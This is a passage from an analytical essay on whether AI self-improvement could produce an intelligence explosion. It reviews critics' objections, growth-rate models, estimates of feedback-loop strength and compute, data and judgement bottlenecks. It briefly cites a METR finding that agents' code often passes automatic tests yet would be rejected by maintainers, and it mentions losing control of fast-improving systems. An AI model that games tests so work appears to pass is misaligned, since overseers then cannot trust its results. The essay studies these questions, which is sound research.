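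That largely answers the objection as an argument against the amplification premise, provided the copies can work together as people do in a good laboratory. They would still need chip factories, power stations and the cooperation of the people who run them, so the slower parts of civilisation would limit the speed of self-improvement.

### Understanding something as complex as oneself

All of these objections allow for some improvement, at some speed. A more radical objection holds that no mind can understand anything as complex as itself. If designing a mind requires understanding it, then people can't build a mind equal to their own, and no machine can build one better than itself. The equivalence premise and the other two would then all be false.

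One version of the claim is that a mind holding a complete model of itself would seem to have no room left for anything else. But a program can contain a full description of itself, and programmers write programs that print their own code as an exercise. People can also understand something by summarising it, without copying every part. An engineer can understand a processor with billions of transistors by thinking about a few dozen kinds of component and how they repeat. And no one person has to understand the whole. The designers of an airliner each know part of it and rely on written records for the rest.

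In another version of the objection, storage isn't the obstacle, but designers must understand how intelligence works. But evolution, as Chalmers notes, produced human intelligence without understanding anything. One could reply that evolution needed a very long history or great luck that engineers can't reproduce. That reply is harder to defend now that developers routinely train neural networks whose workings they can't explain.

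Chiang anticipated this answer, remarking that it seems to assume hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone only has to find and turn. The blog post replying to him names computing power as one. The experiments with GPT-3 and Chinchilla support this up to a point, but each increase in computing power has brought a smaller improvement, so they don't establish an endless loop of self-improvement.

The objection doesn't prove that self-improvement is impossible, but a designer who can't predict what a change will do has to try it, and trials use computing power. Many AI systems working as researchers could run more trials if they had the computers, and they could divide up the work of understanding as human engineers do. A machine that didn't understand its successor might also have reason not to build it. Chalmers suggests that an AI+ could decide that creating successors isn't in its interests,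 and he considers such failures of motivation the most likely reason the process would stop.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts much of what the other critics dispute, including that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. He argues against the claim that growth in machine intelligence will then accelerate and continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

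He points out how much faster this is than most rapid growth. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns against extrapolating such curves. In 1960, a model that fitted past population growth well predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

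He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and growth this fast over so many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit but can't touch the rest, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster.
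4. Resources and the laws of physics eventually stop any kind of growth.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures.

Bostrom had given reasons to expect the opposite. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance:

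rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

If a system puts effort into improving itself in proportion to its intelligence, and the resistance to improvement stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get a curve that rises to infinity, Bostrom assumed that resistance falls as intelligence rises. He based this partly on the steady doubling of chip performance, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad is clearly right about this, and it removes Bostrom's historical support for the fastest scenarios.

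The argument from chess ratings is less secure, because it depends on the scale. In the standard Elo system, a lead of 400 points makes the stronger player's expected score ten times the weaker one's. If a program gains 400 points a decade, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in that ratio. Chalmers had noted that for any measure on which his argument works, there is probably a rescaled one on which it doesn't. Neither side can settle the matter without saying what a system can do at each level, including how much it can contribute to AI research.

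Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet about bottlenecks also applies to Thorstad. Intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles and often find them, which is one reason the world economy is still growing. But they don't get around every obstacle as fast as Bostrom's model requires.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The fish that are hardest to catch stay deep, whoever is fishing, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier. But a thousand people can still catch more in a day than one can, even if each catches less. Large numbers of AI researchers would still face harder discoveries, but their numbers may make up for the difficulty for a while. How long depends on how fast their number grows and how fast discoveries get harder.

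Thorstad's reasons put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. He says explicitly that they don't make one physically impossible. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, published a similar argument that disputes Good's "unquestionably" and calls for an explanation of why machine design should have the kind of feedback an explosion needs. Chalmers and Bostrom don't adequately explain this. But Thorstad is criticising the most ambitious version of the self-improvement argument. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A jump that ended well above the human level would matter a great deal even if growth then slowed.

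### What the "self" includes

None of Chalmers's premises contains the word "self". Each machine in his series builds the next, and the argument works the same way whether the machines are one system or many. Salvaggio's question of November 2026 about what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to therefore doesn't refute a premise, but it does raise the issue of which system has the ability that is supposed to grow. As long as people choose the problems and judge the results, the designer is the whole company, and making the models twice as good at coding doesn't make the company twice as good at designing AI.

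Salvaggio mainly asks what could replace human judgement. He accepts that reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems has given models real abilities, and that writing code suits this kind of training. But he argues that this doesn't show models are getting better at the other skills they would need to improve themselves. In Chalmers's terms, improving the self-amplifying ability may not improve the others.

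He supports this with a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers that people had written but not yet published. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed when they needed to start again. The study covered only two papers, so it is an early sign and can't establish how often this happens.

Salvaggio also doubts that large numbers of agents would help much if they all ran on the same model. If one agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding a good idea, thirty agents searching independently have a 96 per cent chance that at least one will find it, while thirty that think exactly alike still have a 10 per cent chance. Real copies fall in between, because their answers vary by chance and people can give them different instructions. The replies to Chollet and Chiang depend on the benefit of running many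 agents, which shrinks as the copies become more alike.

He doesn't think this makes self-improvement impossible. Developers could combine different models, or train some agents on different data, to get more varied ideas. They would still need a way to judge which ideas deserved a large and expensive experiment, and they can't do that by automatically checking finished code.

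## When a feedback loop speeds itself up

In Thorstad's fishing pond, the catch goes up as more people fish and down as the easy fish run out. The economist Charles Jones had already published an equation for this in 1995, to explain why rich economies hadn't grown faster even though they employed more and more researchers. Applied to AI, the equation gives a condition for the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" happen, and researchers can try to check whether that condition holds.

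### The growth condition

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort. In the Jones model, leaving out a constant,

rate of improvement = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. Economists usually assume that it is lower, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the improvement relative to the level already reached:

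growth rate = R^λ / A^β

With a constant number of researchers, efficiency growth slows whenever β is above zero. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. A laboratory that wants steady growth has to keep adding researchers so that R^λ rises as fast as A^β.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this changes the equation. If better algorithms halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same data centre can run twice as many of them. R then grows in proportion to A without any new chips, and

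growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls. If it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

In this version the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous, but no cleverer, so Ord calls it a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also work on making its AI more intelligent. But the equation doesn't account for shortages of anything else, such as chips for experiments, which would reduce what the extra researchers could achieve.

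### Ten doublings

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6, that factor is 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. If λ is 0.4, the factor is 1.072, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra progress from doubling the effort | 52% | 41% | 32% |
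| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Time for twenty doublings | 45 months | 80 months | 167 months |

In the first column, the lengths of all the doublings form a series with a finite sum:

4 + 4 × 0.933 + 4 × 0.933² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 60 months

The formula therefore diverges near month 60, meaning that efficiency goes to infinity. In the last column it never does.

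A small difference in λ determines whether the loop speeds up or fades. It speeds up if doubling the effort brings 52 per cent more progress, and fades if doubling the effort brings 32 per cent more. Nobody has measured the return to AI research precisely enough to distinguish between the two. But over the first few years, the outcomes differ less than the words "explosion" and "fading" suggest. Even the fading loop completes ten doublings of efficiency, a 1,024-fold increase, in less than five years.

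Four months is also a fast assumption for the first doubling. At the standard estimate of threefold growth a year, it would take 7.6 months, and every time in the table would be nearly twice as long.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. The paper is also the source of the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom, an eighteenfold rise in the effort needed for each doubling of chip performance.

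Such findings show that β is above zero, so a constant number of researchers won't sustain the same rate of progress. People often cite them as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but the loop fades only if β is larger than λ, which is a much stronger claim.

Chips illustrate the difference. When growth is steady, R^λ and A^β rise equally fast, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

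If performance doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the first count by the second gives a λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold, even though this field is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find.

If the chips had been doing the research, they could have supplied the extra effort many times over. Ord describes a model of this kind that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay on ever-shorter doublings. Both give a total of four years. If ideas get harder to find, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the total rises only to about 4.7 years. Solomonoff's model leaves out the main obstacles to the loop, such as the need to build factories and raise capital for each generation of chips.

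For software, Cunningham and colleagues cite *Estimating idea production* by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). Both estimate that progress in algorithms would not sustain its own acceleration without another feedback loop. These estimates again put β above zero, but they don't settle what happens when AI supplies the research effort, which is the additional loop Eth and Davidson set out to study.

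Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### How much a larger workforce helps

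Much of the disagreement is about λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the values that different authors assume. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times, which makes λ about 1.4. If β is still 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the formula would diverge after about 14 months with a λ of 1 and about 9 months with a λ of 1.4.

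A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Economists usually put λ below 1 for people, so a value above 1 is a generous starting assumption, though it might be true of AI systems that can instantly share everything they learn.

Naam argues that λ isn't constant. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents to a hard problem brings roughly logarithmic gains or worse, meaning each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount or less. With logarithmic gains, going from a thousand agents to two thousand would raise research output by 10 per cent, and going from one million to two million would raise it by 5 per cent. With β at 0.5, every doubling of efficiency requires 41 per cent more output to keep growth steady, so a loop with logarithmic returns would fall further behind at every step.

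If those returns apply to AI research as a whole, they would prevent the labour explosion. But the experiments tested how well groups of agents solve a single hard problem, and Naam accepts that returns can be linear when jobs are independent. An AI laboratory has many independent jobs, from repairing code to testing hundreds of possible changes to the training data. Its overall return probably lies between the return on a single hard problem and a linear one, depending on how much progress comes from independent jobs and how much from rare conceptual breakthroughs.

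### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the Jones model, any loop that speeds up also reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to do this. Defenders of the model usually say that its curve may fit well for a while before something stops the growth, as an exponential curve fits the early growth of bacteria in a dish. Ord's paper shows that the model reaches infinity largely because it treats improvement as continuous.

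AI systems improve in steps. Developers design a model, train it, test it and then use it to build the next. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose it is always six months, and each generation adds the square of its capability to the next. Starting from 2, capability goes

2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

That takes two years. Growth is extremely fast, but the value is still finite after any number of steps. The continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity after three months, before the first successor exists.

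Reaching infinite capability in finite time requires infinitely many generations, so each must be shorter than the last, and the lengths must shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. If the generations take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is two years. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, and capability never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even very large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, but small and slowly decreasing gains will do if generation times shrink fast enough.

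He doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its harness, the software around the model, in seconds, but improving only the harness would soon stop helping. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique might take decades.

A minimum generation time replaces the infinity that the formula gave in the worked example with a finite number. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least two months. With λ at 0.6, the doubling time falls to two months around month 30 and stays there. By month 60, efficiency has doubled 25 times in all and is 34 million times its starting level, so the limit would do little to reassure anyone who fears losing control of such a system.

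Ord expects a real explosion, if there is one, to go through similar phases. Growth would be exponential while people do the research. The growth rate would rise as AI takes over and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again at a faster rate, before finally levelling off. The limits of intelligence itself could set the ceiling, but the type of chip, the type of algorithm or the available training data might stop the process much earlier.

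Growth can also outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If a quantity grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, it is still finite at every date. A few months of rising growth rates are therefore not evidence that a singularity is approaching. Continuous equations also allow this kind of growth. For example, if A improves at a rate of A × log A, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

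Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Measured by reliability, the only change is that the last error has disappeared, and the system might still be unable to do other kinds of work.

### A reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop in the terms that epidemiologists use for a disease. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Similarly, a small gain in AI research capability grows over successive development cycles if it leads to more than one further gain of the same size. His reproduction number is

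share of the gain passed on × boost to later research / rate at which research gets harder

When capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, the boost corresponds to λ and the rate of hardening to β. If the whole gain is passed on, the reproduction number is λ/β. In the example where the loop speeds up, this is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If 30 per cent of the gains are lost because the company can't test or use everything its AI produces, the number falls to 0.84 and the loop fades.

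More staff or money can speed up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't show that the loop is above the threshold. A loop could also cross the threshold before anyone noticed a change in pace.

A small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain grows by at most 20 per cent every six months. Burtsev and Ord thus agree that the length of the cycle matters greatly, though Burtsev studies small gains and Ord studies the long-run shape of the curve.

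A loop can also drop back below the threshold. In Burtsev's reference case, capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current research approach, and the rate of hardening is 2/(1 − capability). If the boost that gets through is 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when capability reaches 0.6. Beyond that point, gains die away unless a scientific advance moves the limit. He chose these figures to show how such a loop behaves, not to predict dates.

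Several companies can have a self-amplifying loop between them even if none has one alone. Suppose that each gain at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 at its rival, which copies the idea or hires the people behind it. Each gain then leads to 1.1 others in total. The transformer, for example, spread from Google to its competitors. Measuring only the gains inside one company could therefore understate the strength of the loop.

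### The loop in 2026

All of these calculations need numbers from real laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt in September 2026. Since people still do much of the research, they couldn't assume that research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. They split the loop into three parts and multiplied the elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

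loop strength = (λ/β) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency)

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. When AI does all the work, as in the earlier examples, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the product is λ/β.

For λ/β they used the ratio of growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that companies devote to research, which gives a value of 1, as in the middle column of the worked example.

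They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use. Applying this to algorithms assumes that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute, which is doubtful if the best algorithms only help at large scale.

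With these values, the only unknown is how strongly research effort responds to capability. For the product to exceed 1, that response must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one ECI point more than its predecessor must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is

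ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about half, when it would have to double it.

A loop below the threshold can still add a lot to progress without causing runaway growth. If outside investment doubles efficiency once, a loop strength of 0.56 eventually brings another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.56² more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings.

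The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, because engineers reported it themselves. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they believe the rate has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent rate would be 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a later study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had been up to October 2025.

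Two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI earns its developer more, which pays for more chips, which make the AI better still. If computing power grew in line with spending, and each ECI point raised a company's budget by more than about 15 per cent, that loop could sustain itself even if algorithms never improved. It would be slower, because chips and power stations take time to build.

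A strong loop doesn't have to make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop depends only on abilities that help improve algorithms. Those could accelerate while abilities that matter more to the wider economy lag behind, perhaps because the data for teaching them is scarce. Progress might also come in spurts. If a training process has two stages with equal costs and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double until the other stage improves too.

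### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Naam cites their paper as his model, so the difference must come from the inputs.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive the result is:

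| Assumption | Loop strength | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 | None |
| Efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year | 0.23 | 4.3 times |
| Productivity has doubled, not quadrupled | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| A twofold gain applies only to labour | 0.09 | 11 times |
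| Running AI researchers takes 10% of research spending | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 times |

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's estimate for all stages of training, and the 1.57-fold figure is Patel and Han's for small models. Across these estimates, the loop could be anywhere from well below the threshold to above it. Even with the lower figure, the shortfall is not quite fivefold.

Most of the gap probably arises because only part of the gain in engineers' productivity carries over to research as a whole. The fourfold gain is engineers' own estimate of how much AI helps their work, but research also takes experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or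 about 1.6. A twofold gain multiplies it by 1.26. Naam's range runs almost exactly between these two figures.

The last row of the table reaches the same range by another method, which Cunningham and colleagues describe but don't use for their 9 per cent. They cite evidence that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI researcher. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to total effort. No company has published that figure, but OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. If running AI researchers came to account for close to half of all research spending, the loop could reach the threshold even by this method.

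Naam also relies on records from OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. A 1.6-fold gain over 16 ECI points would again make the loop about five times too weak. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of research effort, because AI could also help people choose better experiments, and a shortage of computing power could keep the number down however good the AI was.

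On present evidence, the fourfold figure is too high to use for research as a whole, so the loop is probably weaker than 0.56. Naam's range is reasonable for the period it covers, but he too calls it a "tentative calibration", and a past average can't show how strong the loop is now. The difference matters even below the threshold. At 0.1 to 0.2, the loop would turn one doubling from outside investment into at most 1.25 doublings, compared with 2.3 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

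Better data would help more than further modelling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), write that experts disagree wildly about how much a large AI workforce would speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how extra capability affects productivity. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams, keep the rest on the old one, and compare how much each half improved the next system.

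## Computing power, data and human judgement as limits

A single figure for the strength of the self-improvement loop averages over all the work that goes into a new model. AI might speed up most of that work enormously without speeding up the rest. Researchers need computers for their experiments, data to train on, and a way to tell good results from bad ones. If one of these stays fixed while everything else grows, a loop that is strong on average can stall.

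### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough computers for 100 experiments a week. If it hires 90 more researchers but buys no more computers, it can still run only 100 experiments a week. If progress depends only on the number of experiments, the new staff add nothing, and researchers and computers are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. But a larger team might plan each experiment better, or stop it as soon as it has clearly failed. The more that extra thought can replace experiments, the closer researchers and computers are to substitutes.

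Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 for perfect complements. In the standard formula, any value below 1 means that output has a ceiling if one input stays fixed, however much of the other is available. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applied the formula to AI research. With computing power fixed and both inputs equally important at the start,

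speed of research = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is the amount of thinking that people and AI put into research, relative to today.

| σ | Speed with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | No ceiling |

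Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing power would soon stop recursive self-improvement, based on an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson replies that the studies behind such estimates cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an AI workforce could grow a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones.

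A comment under his post adds that the formula treats both inputs alike. At a σ of about 0.7, it implies that modern chips would make a company with today's staff and one abacus only about six times faster. That is absurd, so the formula can't hold over such a wide range from every starting point. Factories are therefore a poor guide to how large an obstacle computing power is, though it could still be one.

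### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the rental price of chips. Their method relies on prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per employee:

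ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, a value at which computing and labour are strong substitutes. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to wages, that σ would mean about 380 times as much computing per employee, compared with about three times as much for a σ of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. If the price of computing halves but the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1 per cent of that run's size costs five times as much. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company could afford. Their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

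The two estimates differ because operations got much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing in both cases, which means they were replacing staff with cheaper computing if its price fell, or paying more for computing they couldn't do without if its price rose.

Neither estimate is secure. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements. The second version has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant,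 and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

If σ is above 1, the growth condition from the labour explosion still applies. If it is below 1, the loop eventually slows unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

### How much computing goes into exploration

The one-to-three ratio came from a press report on OpenAI's spending, and Epoch AI notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates "research" from "training". Epoch AI therefore combined the two, which totaled about $5 billion in 2024, and estimated that the final training runs for released models accounted for about a tenth of that spending.

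The other 90 per cent paid for generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, as well as the experiments that people often use to describe all of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, with final runs taking 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. These are shares of money, which differ from shares of operations because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. During experiments, chips stand idle between jobs and while people fix errors.

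Spending this much on exploration shows that companies value it, but more thought might still replace some of it. Because the spending is so large, AI researchers could save a lot by planning better. If better planning had halved the cost of what OpenAI learned from that $4.5 billion, the company could have explored twice as much on the same budget.

Davidson expects smaller, better-chosen experiments to bring savings of this kind. He also points out that better algorithms reduce the computing that each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at that level. Forethought makes the same point about training runs.

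A small experiment may not show what works in a large model. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. This fits the evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If researchers need experiments that are, say, 1 per cent the size of the largest run, better algorithms don't ease this limit, because they make the largest run more powerful too.

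Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Even so, progress in algorithms didn't slow down. That is good evidence against perfect complements, but some of the measured progress came from making training runs larger and might not have continued with a fixed stock of chips.

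Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, which would mean a shortage of computing power does little to slow the loop until its later stages. But the speedup varies widely within that range. By his formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up research tenfold at the bottom and 32-fold at the top. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, within a year, software improvements alone could have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He wrote the post quickly and says he could easily change his mind.

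### What generated data can replace

Training data is also a limit, because people write only so much text. Cunningham and colleagues describe better filtering of that text as a one-time gain. They think data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, because companies can build more software environments in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. AI could help build these environments too.

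Generated data works best when answers are easy to check. A model can write a million mathematics exercises, attempt each one many times and keep only the solutions that a program accepts. Even if nine in ten attempts are wrong, the accepted solutions are good enough to train on. A model can also write business plans, but finding out which ones make money would take real customers. Generating text can rearrange what a model already knows or draw new conclusions from it, but it can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

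Better algorithms could also get more out of existing data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's limited data added 0.16 to its loss. A method that learned as much from one token as Chinchilla did from ten would cut this to about 0.09 without any new text. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that most algorithmic progress has come from using data more efficiently, in which case data needn't become a bottleneck. But they also cite Millidge, who attributes the progress to the data itself. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't easily tell which view is right.

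### Choosing problems and judging results

AI is hardest to train for work that no program can score, such as deciding which question is worth asking and whether an answer is any good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the second was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

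For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. It did not see the original paper, whose authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of Kirgis's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

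The agents went wrong when those first ideas failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution. Separate AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

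Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the reviews, because a program that could reliably recognise good research could be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second test on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had much the same outcome. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. They also don't know how much of the progress at AI companies depends on answering open-ended questions and how much on improving a known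 score, which agents do much better.

Even a clear score can fail to measure what people want. METR reports in its *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed automatic tests.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. METR found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found some gains more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study omits several newer models, including Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. The point at which agents' progress levels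 off may therefore already have changed.

### Growth spurts

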